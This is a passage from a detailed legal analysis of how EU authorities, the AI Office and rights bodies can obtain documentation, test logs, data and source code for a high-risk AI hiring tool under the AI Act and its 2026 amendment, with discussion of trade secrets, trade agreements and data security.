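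Article 21 doesn't require the authority to suspect a breach, so the authority could request the records without any complaint. The article also doesn't set a deadline for the answer or specify how detailed the authority's reasons must be. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*, the duty to answer these requests starts on the same dates as the duty to complete the files.

The company replies with a test report. To pass, the tool could put at most 5% of well-qualified applicants in the bottom half of the ranking. It put 48 of the 1,000 well-qualified applicants in the test data there, or 4.8%, so it passed.

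#### Documentation and data

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. Where appropriate, the company can provide access remotely instead of sending copies.

The investigators find that 40 of the 1,000 applications mention a long illness. The tool put 12 of these (30%) in the bottom half, compared with 36 of the other 960 (3.75%). At the lower rate, only one or two of the 40 would be expected there, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The group was too small for its results to raise the overall figure above the threshold.

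If the company had used sensitive health data to check for bias, Article 4a of the amended Act would require it to prevent "other parties" from accessing that data. The company could cite this rule to refuse the authority access. That reading seems to me to conflict with the law's purpose, since a provider could then shield its bias tests from inspection by using sensitive data in them, but the text doesn't settle the point.

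#### Testing the tool and reading its code

The data show a gap but don't prove that the illness caused it, because the 40 CVs may have something else in common. The investigators can test the tool themselves. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, which also covers AI systems, lets an authority acquire a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it. Article 74 lets authorities do this remotely. The investigators could open an account as an employer and submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year illness. If the CV with the illness consistently ranks lower, they have strong evidence that the illness is the cause, and they don't need the company's cooperation to get it.

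Source code is the last resort. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.
- Tests and audits based on the company's data and documentation are exhausted or have proved insufficient.

Good evidence from the earlier steps can make these conditions harder to meet. If the paired CVs already provide enough proof, the company can argue that the authority doesn't need its code. That argument is weaker if the company disputes the result, for example by blaming a setting that the employer chose. The authority may then need the code to find out how that setting affects the score.

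The code may also reveal less than investigators hope. If a tool uses machine learning, the code shows how the program trains and runs the model, but the learned parameters largely determine each person's rank. Oddly, the Act is clearer about a private assessor's access to the model than about a regulator's. Annex VII expressly gives notified bodies access to parameters, while Article 74(13) mentions only source code. A regulator could try to obtain the parameters under its general powers to demand technical information, though a company might contest this.

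If the tool poses a serious risk in at least two Member States, the authority can propose a joint investigation with other regulators or the Commission. The AI Office would help coordinate it.

### Facts about the underlying model

The company might reply that the low scores come from a general-purpose language model licensed from a larger firm and that it doesn't know how that firm tested the model. The authority should then ask what information the two companies agreed to share. Article 25 requires them to specify in writing what information and technical access the hiring company needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made fines for breaching this duty subject to the €15 million or 3% maximum.

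If the authority still can't finish its investigation after making all appropriate efforts to get the information, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office under Article 75(3). The AI Office must enforce access and supply the information within 30 days.

The main weakness is that the AI Office supplies only what it considers relevant. The national investigators might want every test of how the model responds to descriptions of illness, but the AI Office could decide that a summary is enough. Article 75(3) also has no rule for what happens if the model's developer takes longer than 30 days to hand over something the AI Office doesn't already have.

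Under Article 88 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), national authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models, where this is necessary and proportionate to help them with their tasks. Those powers include demanding documents from the developer and evaluating the model, but Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond.

### The AI Office's requests and decisions

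If a large AI company had built the hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would investigate the provider. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* shows that the AI Office already had supervisory powers over such tools before the amendment, but the article didn't make them exclusive. The amended article does, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. National authorities still supervise outside employers that use the tool, so one applicant's complaint could lead to two investigations.

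A national authority that suspects the provider of a breach can ask the AI Office to act. It must name the provider, describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and send the request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The office can also act on its own initiative or on a complaint, so applicants don't have to rely on the national authority.

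Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can ask for documentation, data and source code by simple request or by decision. In both cases it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline.

A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, and the AI Office must tell it so. If the company does answer, it can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information. A decision is binding, but the company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review it. A company that disobeys a decision risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus a penalty for each day of delay of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, the daily penalty could reach €500,000.

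The rules are less clear about an incomplete answer to a simple request. Article 75a mentions fines only for incorrect or misleading voluntary answers, while Article 75c allows them for incomplete answers to "a request", without distinguishing between the two kinds of request. The difference may be small in practice, because a company that volunteers its successful test runs and leaves out the failures has arguably misled the AI Office.

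Simple requests are probably most useful for routine questions, or when a company expects a decision to follow if it declines. They work poorly in urgent cases, because the company can let the deadline pass and the AI Office then has to start again by issuing a decision.

The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works, which might avoid the argument over source code and parameters. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

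The AI Office may use information collected under Article 75a only for the purpose of the AI Act. This limit could affect an equality body that wants the same records for a discrimination case, although its own access falls under Article 77.

### How long the records last

Article 18 requires providers to keep the file for ten years, along with any decisions by a notified body. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy for the same period and answers regulators' reasoned requests. A regulator in Lisbon can therefore get the file on an American hiring tool without pursuing a company in California.

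The rule doesn't mention the data sets, so a company may have deleted them before a regulator requests them under Article 74(12).

Providers and deployers can delete logs much sooner. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other laws require longer. If an applicant complains three months after a rejection, the national authority immediately refers the case to the AI Office, and the AI Office takes its full four months to reply, the log of that applicant's ranking may already be gone.

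The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents. The AI Act gives national authorities no equivalent express power, so they should ask for the logs early or check whether national law lets them order a company to keep them.

The AI Office's power to fine also expires five years after an infringement, or five years after the infringement ends if it was continuous. Records that reveal a breach may therefore outlast the AI Office's power to fine for it if the breach ended soon after launch.

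### Fines for missing or false information

Under Article 99, a provider that doesn't keep the file or answer a reasoned request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for incorrect information fell from €7.5 million to €1 million.

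If the small company behind the hiring tool has a turnover of €20 million, it risks a fine of up to €600,000 for breaching its main duties but only up to €200,000 for giving the authority a false answer. A company whose logs prove a serious breach may therefore be tempted to leave them out. It could be fined for both if the authority noticed, so the deterrent depends largely on whether investigators can spot a missing test run.

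National authorities may also find it harder to punish a refusal to open data sets or source code. Article 99 sets the €15 million maximum for breaches of listed provider duties, which include demonstrating conformity on a reasoned request but not giving access under Article 74. A refusal might breach both requirements. If it breaches only Article 74, the penalty depends on national law. The AI Office doesn't have this problem, because Article 75c lets it apply the €15 million or 3% maximum to a breach of any applicable provision of the Act.

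### Police and migration files

Some public authorities develop their own AI systems, which makes them providers. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of a biometric, law enforcement or migration system, Article 78 requires the technical documentation to stay on the authority's premises. If a police force buys its system from a private company, the company holds the documentation and this rule doesn't apply.

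Even under this rule, the police must let the market surveillance authority see the documentation or obtain a copy immediately on request. For these systems, Article 74 requires that authority to be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, including independence.

Only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read the file or a copy of it. A regulator with one cleared official who understands machine learning can therefore examine very few police systems, whatever its legal powers. Regulators may also have little leverage over an uncooperative police force, because Article 99 lets each Member State decide how far its public bodies can be fined.

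## Direct access for rights bodies or access through one authority

Applicants whom the hiring tool marked down after a long illness might complain to their country's equality body instead of the market surveillance authority. The equality body enforces discrimination law, not the AI Act, but it would need the same test logs to find out what happened. Article 77 of the Act sets out how it can get them.

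The 2024 version of that article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended it six days earlier. No rights body ever used the original power, so both sides are relying on predictions. Nobody can cite a company that had to answer nine copies of the same request, or an authority that delayed acting on one.

### How the text changed

The European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows the 2024 wording, under a notice that the amendment has changed it. The table compares the 2024 wording with the proposal the Commission sent to the European Parliament and Council in November 2025 and with the current law.

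| | 2024 text | Proposal, November 2025 | Amendment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rights body asks | Not specified | The market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority |
| Systems covered | Annex III only | No such limit | No such limit |
| What it can get | Documentation | Information or documentation | Information or documentation |
| Form | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, by electronic means |
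| Duty of the market surveillance authority | None to hand over documents | To grant access | To grant access without undue delay |
| Duty of the rights body | To inform the authority of each request | To cooperate closely with the authority | To cooperate closely, with respect for each side's independence |
| Clause protecting the body's other powers | No | No | Yes |
| Technical testing | On a reasoned request to the authority | Unchanged | Unchanged |

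Rights bodies can no longer request documentation directly from providers and deployers. The 2024 text let them demand documentation but didn't say whom to ask. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) interprets this as a right to go straight to providers and deployers. (The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions.) The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission read it the same way in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government. But it also asked for official guidance to confirm the point, so it may have expected some companies to disagree.

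In other respects, the new text gives rights bodies more access. For example, if a high-risk medical device that diagnoses skin disease works worse on dark skin, an equality body can now ask for its file. The 2024 text didn't allow this because the device falls under Annex I. Rights bodies still can't request files for machinery, cars or aircraft, because Article 77 doesn't apply to products in Section B of that annex.

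A rights body can also ask for a provider's assessment that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules. Under the 2024 text, the provider could have answered that an exempt system isn't high-risk, so Article 77 didn't cover it. The new access is useful because the public register no longer gives the reasons for an exemption, though it doesn't help journalists or applicants. IHREC opposed the new channel but welcomed the wider scope.

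The word "information" may also matter. A market surveillance authority learns things that never enter the provider's file, such as the results of a trial on real applicants or complaints about the same tool from elsewhere. The new wording plausibly covers these, but its clumsy drafting leaves that open to dispute.

The change of format has a drawback as well as a benefit. With a machine-readable table of 1,000 test applications, an equality body can count for itself how the 40 people with a long-term illness fared, which would take far longer with scanned pages. But the new text drops the right to an accessible format and requires only the language to be accessible. IHREC had wanted rights bodies to choose between raw data and a form that lawyers without AI training could use. The new text doesn't settle who must write the explanation such a lawyer would need.

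### Testing when the documents aren't enough

Even complete documents may not show why a group did badly. In such cases, Article 77(3) lets a rights body send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request to organise technical testing of the system. The authority must organise the testing within a reasonable time and with the "close involvement" of the rights body.

If the authority tested the hiring tool only with pairs of CVs that differ by a two-year absence for illness, the equality body would probably know that this isn't enough, because many disabled people have repeated short absences instead. The equality body's staff could add CVs with such absences if they helped to design the test, but if they only received the results, they might discover the omission after the test had been run.

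National and EU officials were discussing this question in late 2025, in a draft interpretative note on Article 77. Under the draft, as IHREC describes it, close involvement meant consulting the rights body on the test plan, having a designated contact person within that body during the test, and sharing detailed results with it. IHREC wanted the body to take part at every stage. It also asked for maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks, because the draft made "reasonable time" depend partly on the authority's capacity.

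A rights body can ask for testing only if the documentation is insufficient to establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law. Article 77 doesn't specify who decides whether it is insufficient. IHREC proposed treating the documents as insufficient if they lack necessary facts, such as where the data came from or how error rates differ between protected groups, or if the body can't understand them. This seems a sensible standard, and it would give authorities a reason to pass on complete files, because an authority that withheld the results for disabled applicants might then have to organise a test to replace them.

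The amendment extended access to documents but not the right to testing. Article 77(3) still covers only high-risk systems, so a body that doubts an exemption can read the provider's reasons but may have to show that the exemption is wrong before it can get a test. Under the same paragraph, the 2024 law already relied on the market surveillance authority for technical work, and the later dispute was about documents.

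### The case for asking the company directly

IHREC mainly objected that the authority would become a gatekeeper, creating "an unnecessary layer and potential block to effective fundamental rights regulation". IHREC expected friction, delay and refusals while a rights body was still gathering the evidence it needed to argue its case.

Equality bodies and human rights institutions across Europe took the same view. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission from the Dutch human rights institute to its parliament, attached a joint statement by their two networks, Equinet and ENNHRI. Speaking for more than 60 national bodies, the networks warned of "delays, information filtering, and dependency on MSA capacity and willingness to act". (An MSA is a market surveillance authority.)

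Filtering could happen without bad faith. An official who usually deals with product safety might receive the hiring tool's file, see that the tool passed its overall test, and forward the test report without the data on individual applications because the report seems to answer the question. The equality body would then not see how much worse the tool treated people with a long illness. It could compare what it received with the list of contents in Annex IV and ask for the rest, but it would have to notice the gap first.

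The independence argument for direct access is that rights bodies should control their own investigations. Without direct access, an equality body that suspects a welfare agency's risk-scoring tool of discrimination may have to explain its suspicion to another part of the same state before it has seen any evidence. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to act impartially, but they set their own priorities and may not prioritize another body's request.

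These concerns are more serious for police and migration systems. EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), signed by about forty organisations, warned in April that the change would limit rights bodies' capacity to "directly request essential documentation from companies and public institutions". In its joint position on the agreed text in June, EDRi added that relying on market surveillance authorities could slow access and weaken independent oversight of these systems. People may never find out that a police system has flagged them. They can't complain if they don't know, so a rights body may have to start the investigation itself.

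However, the secrecy rules may be a bigger obstacle here than having to send requests through the market surveillance authority. The authority for these systems must be independent, so the request doesn't go through the interior ministry. Where a police force has developed its own system, only security-cleared staff of the authority may read the technical documentation. That rule might have kept an equality body from reading it under the 2024 text too.

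IHREC pointed out that rights bodies also can't see the restricted section of the EU database. A body that doesn't know a system exists can't request its file, either directly or through another authority. IHREC suggested that market surveillance authorities provide detailed summaries or redacted extracts from that section. For police systems, this might help rights bodies more than a direct right to documents they can't identify.

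### The case for a single channel

The Commission explained the change only briefly. In its memorandum to the European Parliament and Council, it called its amendments technical and said there were no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment. Its estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million are for the whole package. It said it was changing Article 77 to clarify the scope of cooperation and which bodies benefit from it, and to strengthen that cooperation. The new text adds the aims of coherent application and streamlined procedures.

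The European Parliament and Council kept this reasoning. In the amendment's preamble, they also argued that supervision under different laws shouldn't lead to overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement. A company might reasonably worry about all three if several bodies with separate legal mandates asked for different parts of the same file and drew different conclusions.

IHREC itself supplied some of the best evidence that duplication could be a problem. Ireland has designated nine rights bodies under Article 77, and IHREC saw "a real risk of duplicative requests" unless they coordinated. If every Member State had nine, a company that sold its hiring tool throughout the EU could in theory receive requests from 243 bodies. With the new channel, it would receive them from 27 national authorities, or somewhat more where a country divides supervision among several regulators.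 That is far fewer, but only a company under the AI Office's supervision comes close to having a single contact.

The 2024 text already partly addressed duplication by requiring rights bodies to inform the market surveillance authority of every request. An authority that received two notices about the same tool could have put the two bodies in touch. IHREC proposed building on this with a national gateway for standard notifications, run through the existing market surveillance structure, while rights bodies kept their direct access. This would have dealt with much of the duplication without letting the authority decide which body received which documents. However, a company would still have had to reply to each body, and might have received overlapping requests before anyone compared the notices.

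Enforcement is a stronger argument for the single channel. Article 99's fines for withheld or false information apply to requests from notified bodies and competent authorities, and the Act's definition of a competent authority doesn't include rights bodies as such. If a company had ignored a direct letter from an equality body under the 2024 text, the penalty would have depended on national law, and there might not have been one. If it ignores a reasoned request from the market surveillance authority, it risks a fine under Article 99. An equality body that goes through the authority may therefore wait longer for the file but have a better chance of getting it from an uncooperative company.

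Access through one authority also lets rights bodies draw on its expertise. An authority that has examined several hiring tools will notice a missing log or an odd threshold sooner than an equality body that sees one file a year. If it is already investigating the tool, it can forward a file it holds, which should be quicker than asking the company again. But under the 2024 text a rights body could have had this help if it chose to ask, so these advantages are a clearer argument for cooperation than for making the authority the only route.

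IHREC listed several provisions under which market surveillance authorities must also inform or consult rights bodies, for example after a serious incident or when they identify a risk to fundamental rights. It asked for notice of serious incidents by the next working day, and for referrals even before an authority had decided to open a formal evaluation. An equality body that heard about a suspect hiring tool this way would know what to request, whether it had direct access or had to go through an authority.

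### Whether the authority can refuse

Data protection authorities took a position between the two camps. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS welcomed a central point of contact because it would reduce the burden on companies, but warned that sending every request through it could be inefficient. They wanted the market surveillance authority to act only as an administrative contact that passes requests on, without assessing whether they are necessary or proportionate.

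Data protection authorities had less to lose than equality bodies, because data protection law already lets them question companies directly. Their support for streamlining is therefore weak evidence that the new channel will suit bodies without such powers. When the EDPB announced the opinion, its chair, Anu Talus, stressed that data protection authorities must keep "a central role" in matters of personal data.

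The legislators accepted some of their advice. Under the new Article 77(1a), the market surveillance authority must grant access to the material, including by requesting it from the provider or deployer, "where necessary and without undue delay". The legislators added "without undue delay" and a clause that protects the powers and independence of rights bodies. They didn't state that the intermediary's role is purely administrative, and the wording leaves the point open.

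"Where necessary" could apply to either part of that sentence:

- If it applies to requesting the material, the authority contacts the company only when it doesn't already have the file. This is the more natural purpose of the phrase, and it gives the authority no power to judge the rights body's request.
- If it applies to granting access, the authority may refuse when it considers access unnecessary. The preamble gives this reading some support, because it applies "without undue delay" to the authority's whole response. If that half of the phrase covers the whole sentence, a lawyer could argue that "where necessary" does too.

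The first reading only partly solves the problem, because Article 77(1) separately requires access to be necessary for the rights body's mandate, and the authority's duty is "subject to the conditions" of the article. The 2024 text also had a necessity condition, but the company receiving the request would have been the first to invoke it. An official is less likely than the company to refuse in order to hide a bad result, but can refuse without risking a fine.

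On the most defensible interpretation, the rights body decides what its mandate requires, and the authority can refuse only requests that plainly fall outside that mandate. An equality body couldn't easily remain independent, as the amended article requires, if a product regulator could overrule its view of what a discrimination case needs. But a reluctant authority could reply that the data protection authorities asked the legislators to rule out such an assessment of requests, and the legislators didn't.

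IHREC argued of the 2024 text that Article 77(3) requires a reasoned request for testing, whereas Article 77(1) doesn't require one for documents. That argument still helps rights bodies, because an authority that demands a detailed legal justification before it releases a file is asking for more than the article requires. The equality body should only have to identify its mandate and the tool, and explain briefly why it needs the file.

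### Which bodies keep a direct route

Recital 36 in the amendment's preamble confirms that rights bodies keep any power they have under other EU or national laws to question companies directly. EDRi called this "supposedly better" than blocking such powers, but was disappointed that the AI Act no longer provides them. The recital creates no new powers, so how much it helps each body depends on the powers that body already had.

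Data protection authorities are in the best position to get documentation directly. EU privacy law entitles them to all the information they need from a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and from a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. An employer that uses an AI tool to rank applicants is a controller. The company that made the tool is usually also a controller for the old applications it used in training. But if the employer runs the tool on its own servers, the company may be neither controller nor processor for the rankings. Even a data protection authority may then need to use Article 77 to get part of the file.

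Equality bodies have a less certain claim to direct access. Equinet and ENNHRI argued that the Commission's proposal could conflict with Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499, which requires effective access to the documents needed to establish whether discrimination has occurred. The new clause protecting other powers weakens this objection because it leaves Member States free to provide direct access in their own laws. However, the extent of that access may vary between states. Because a directive binds states, an equality body usually can't enforce it against a private company without a national law.

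Those national laws may also focus on the employer, which is normally the party accused of discrimination. In our example, the employer has the instructions for use and the rankings, while the software company has the test logs. An equality body that can question only the employer therefore has no direct access to the logs, which are the more useful evidence.

Human rights institutions often depend on less binding rules. According to the joint statement, the Paris Principles, the UN standards for accrediting these institutions, call for free access to documents without prior written notice. A lack of that access may count against an institution's accreditation, but the Principles don't themselves oblige a software company to share its documents.

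Bodies with no separate power over companies therefore lose the most. An ombudsman might be able to question a welfare agency but not the firm that built its software. The 2024 text would have given the ombudsman a direct right to the firm's file, which the market surveillance authority must now obtain for it. In a neighbouring country, an equality body with strong national powers could write to the same firm directly. This unevenness fits poorly with the aim of consistent enforcement, and companies will still receive some of the direct requests that the amendment was meant to reduce.

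### No fixed deadline

"Without undue delay" is better than the Commission's proposal, which set no standard of speed, but it still gives a rights body no fixed date by which the authority must respond. If the authority doesn't have the hiring tool's file, it must first request it from the company, and Article 21 sets no deadline for the company's answer either. A direct request under the 2024 text would also have had no deadline, but the rights body would have had to wait only for the company.

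The equality body could lose evidence because of the delay. Providers and deployers may delete automatic logs after six months, and applicants may have little time to bring a discrimination claim under national law. As soon as a complaint arrives, an equality body should therefore use whatever powers national law gives it to ask the employer to preserve its logs. It should request the provider's file separately.

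The AI Office's deadlines for answering national authorities don't cover an equality body's request for documents. Where the AI Office supervises the provider, it has the same role as a market surveillance authority. It would therefore presumably be the intermediary, but Article 77 has no special procedure for this.

Those cases raise another problem, because the AI Office may use what it collects under its own investigative powers only for the purpose of the AI Act. Passing on the file seems to serve that purpose, since Article 77 exists to help rights bodies enforce other laws. But a company could still object when the equality body tried to use the file in court, and the amendment doesn't resolve the conflict.

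The procedure for cross-border requests is also unclear. If an Irish equality body needs the file of a company based in Spain, the Irish authority may have to seek help from its Spanish counterpart. The data protection authorities asked for a workable procedure for such cases, with prompt answers. The final text contains only a general duty of mutual assistance between market surveillance authorities and rights bodies.

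### The interpretative note

The draft interpretative note could have settled some of these questions. A subgroup of the AI Board, where Member States coordinate their application of the Act, was due to discuss a revised draft on 9 December 2025, the day after IHREC sent its comments. No final version appears to have been published. The draft interpreted the 2024 wording, so its treatment of access to documents would now need rewriting, but its explanation of testing would still be useful.

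IHREC welcomed the draft's broad view of which laws count as protecting fundamental rights, but wanted it to name data protection and equality law. It also objected to any suggestion that rights bodies must give extended reasons for requesting documents. A revised note could say that they need not, and explain that "where necessary" refers to contacting the company. The note would be guidance, however, so a court could still read the article differently.

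Member States can address delay before the note is issued. IHREC recommended national protocols that set maximum response times for the information market surveillance authorities must give rights bodies. An authority could agree a similar limit for document requests, such as ten working days to forward a file it already holds and a further fixed period if it has to ask the company.

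## The case for limiting what regulators see

The company behind the hiring tool may not want any authority, whether an equality body or a market surveillance authority, to read its whole file. Industry associations raised this objection months before the Commission proposed the 2026 amendment. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), a list of requests from a trade association for digital companies, called for an end to the registration of high-risk systems and to authorities' access to source code. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, also wanted to abolish registration and what it called "unjustified access to source code". DIGITALEUROPE repeated both requests in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026).

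The European Parliament and Council kept regulators' access to source code and gave the AI Office the same power. They also kept registration, with a shorter entry for exempt systems. Companies that want to disclose less must therefore rely on the limits already in the Act and argue for applying them strictly.

### Which parts of the file are trade secrets

A competitor would gain most from the tool's source code and learned parameters. Some other parts of the file would be of little use to it:

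| Part of the file | Use to a competitor | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and parameters | High | Mostly when other checks fail |
| Rules for selecting and cleaning data | High, because outsiders can't easily work them out | Show whose records the company removed |
| Data that the company collected and labelled itself | High if it was expensive to produce | Lets the regulator recount the results |
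| Data from public sources | Low | Shows where a bias may come from |
| Test logs and results for each group | Low for building a tool, high for advertising against one | Show whether the tool harms people |
| Reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Low | Show what the company knew before sale |

EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, doubt that large collections of public web data meet this test, since others in the field could gather the same material. They think a company has a stronger claim to trade secrecy for its instructions for selecting data, or for specialised data such as medical images annotated by its own staff. Their article is about general-purpose models,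 but the same definition applies to a hiring tool.

Test results are harder to classify. A rival couldn't build a better tool from knowing that this one put 30% of well-qualified applicants with a long illness in the bottom half. But under the preamble to the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information has commercial value if disclosing it would harm the holder's business interests. The company could lose customers if this figure were disclosed, so a court might accept it as a secret. The company would still have to identify the results it wanted to protect. Margoni and King cite a survey of national cases in which courts routinely rejected claims as vague as "all company information".

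### What Article 78 protects

Even a valid trade secret gives a company no general right to refuse a regulator's request for information. The Trade Secrets Directive leaves other disclosure duties intact, including rules that let public authorities collect information for their work, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. The AI Act's provision on reasoned requests is one such rule.

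*Directive (EU) 2016/943* allows people to learn a trade secret by observing or testing a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. An equality body that opened an employer account on a hiring tool and submitted pairs of CVs could rely on this provision by analogy, but the tool's provider might reply that its terms of service forbid such tests.

The AI Act mainly protects secrets after companies have handed them over. *Article 78*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, as well as investigations, court proceedings and national security. Article 77 applies the same duty to public bodies that protect fundamental rights when they obtain documents under it. The 2026 amendment didn't change Article 78.

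Margoni and King call confidentiality "reactive" when it restricts what authorities pass on without cancelling the company's duty to disclose. The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies confidentiality by the need for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. On that reasoning, confidentiality exists partly so that regulators can share files, so it is an odd reason to withhold files from them.

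Article 78 doesn't protect trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Two of these are the exercise of free expression, including by the media, and the disclosure of wrongdoing to protect the general public interest (Nachtrab, 2019, *The Trade Secrets Directive*). An engineer who gave a journalist the hiring tool's failed tests could therefore have a defence if the company sued. An official who did the same might still be punished under national official secrecy rules.

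Authorities may exchange information with each other and issue warnings, so a regulator can keep a tool's code confidential and still warn employers that the tool marks down people who have been ill. The Commission and Member States can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Article 78 allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing an AI system's risk and exercising their powers. This is the article's most useful limit for a company that wants to disclose less. If the company keeps its test logs in the same database as its customer list and prices, it has good reason to leave out the list and prices. It has a much weaker case for sending a summary instead of the logs, because only the logs would reveal failed runs.

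### Who decides what is secret

Article 78 has no procedure for settling a dispute about what is necessary. Gauci, who runs a law firm in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this favours companies, because a regulator has to justify its request while a company can cause delay merely by asserting confidentiality. This was a prediction, since he wrote in July 2025, shortly before Article 78 began to apply. He also attributes to Article 78 a phrase about effective enforcement that it doesn't contain. But he is right about the missing procedure, and his remedy is practical. The company would have 30 days to substantiate its claim, after which the regulator could examine the material in a secure setting.

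Margoni and King find the beginnings of such a procedure in existing case law. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. When the customer asked how the check worked, the credit-scoring company invoked trade secrecy. The Court of Justice held that the company must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically put the trade secret first.

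The public procurement case *Antea Polska* led to a similar rule. A public body must ask for evidence before accepting a bidder's claim that its information is secret. If the claim is valid, the body must still disclose the essential content in a neutral form as far as possible.

Margoni and King call their model "authority-mediated trade secrecy". For the hiring tool, it would work roughly like this:

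1. The company identifies each item it considers secret and explains what harm disclosure would cause.
2. The authority examines the item, accepts or rejects the claim, and gives reasons that a court can review.
3. If the authority accepts the claim, the company still provides a description that others can use. For example, it could state that it removed CVs with gaps of more than five years without revealing the software that found them.

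The two judgments concern disclosure to a customer and to rival bidders, so they don't directly settle what a market surveillance authority may see. But they undermine the argument for withholding records from it, because in both cases the public authority had to see the disputed material to judge the claim.

The model works less well when an equality body asks for the file. That body is also a public authority with a duty of confidentiality, so there is little reason to give it the version meant for outsiders. If the market surveillance authority had to rule on every secrecy claim first, companies would gain another way to delay access. Margoni and King themselves warn that limited administrative capacity could become a bottleneck, and an overworked regulator might accept claims without examining them.

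The 2026 amendment created a procedure of this kind only for companies under investigation by the AI Office. They can see the office's file under terms negotiated to protect other companies' business secrets. If the parties can't agree, the AI Office sets the terms. The office may still disclose and use any information it needs to prove an infringement, so a supplier's secret could reach a competitor if it were needed as proof.

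### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Trade negotiators have a separate reason to limit access. Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from foreign companies, because a government could pass the code to domestic competitors or require companies to disclose it before they can sell in the country.

These commitments affected the AI Act while the EU was still drafting it. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, a press report on the documents, the Commission's trade department sent the digital policy department several requests about the draft, and the Commission narrowed regulators' access because of a digital trade agreement.

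The scope of these clauses depends on their exceptions:

| | Agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, Article 19.16 | Agreement between the EU and the UK, Article 207 |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Demanding the transfer of source code or access to it |
| Exception for regulators | A specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action | Competition cases, and rules on the public safety of users online |
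| Exception for courts | Yes | Yes |

Under the North American clause, a regulator investigating a complaint about a hiring tool could demand the tool's code if safeguards prevented unauthorised disclosure. A rule requiring every foreign company to file its code before sale would probably breach the clause.

The European clause is harder for an AI regulator to use, since discrimination in hiring is not a competition matter and not obviously an online safety one. To demand a British company's code, an EU authority might have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to enforce other laws. The AI Act allows demands for source code only as a last resort, which would help the authority show that its demand was necessary. The British company couldn't invoke the agreement in an EU court, so the British government would have to take up the dispute.

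Neither trade agreement clause covers test logs, data sets or the reasons for accepting a risk, so neither justifies a company withholding its error rates for disabled applicants.

### The file as a target

A record of failed tests can help people who want to exploit a system. If the log for a border camera shows that it often misses people who wear a certain kind of glasses, someone could wear them to avoid detection. The EU's legislators accepted this argument for police and migration systems. Article 78 keeps some of the documentation on police premises and restricts what authorities do with information they have exchanged in confidence about systems used by police, border or asylum authorities. If disclosing that information would endanger security, they must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the authority that uses the system. They may not exchange sensitive operational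 data.

Someone could misuse a hiring tool's testing file, for instance to learn which phrases raise an applicant's score. The greater danger is probably to the applicants themselves, because the file may hold thousands of job applications containing work histories and perhaps details of illnesses. Rights bodies can request machine-readable records, which would also be quicker for a thief to copy and search.

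Hackers have stolen confidential files from regulators before. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which it was then assessing. Some of the material appeared online the following month, and the agency found that the hackers had altered some emails in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission revealed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its system for company filings. It later accused a group of making at least $4.1 million by trading on unpublished company results.

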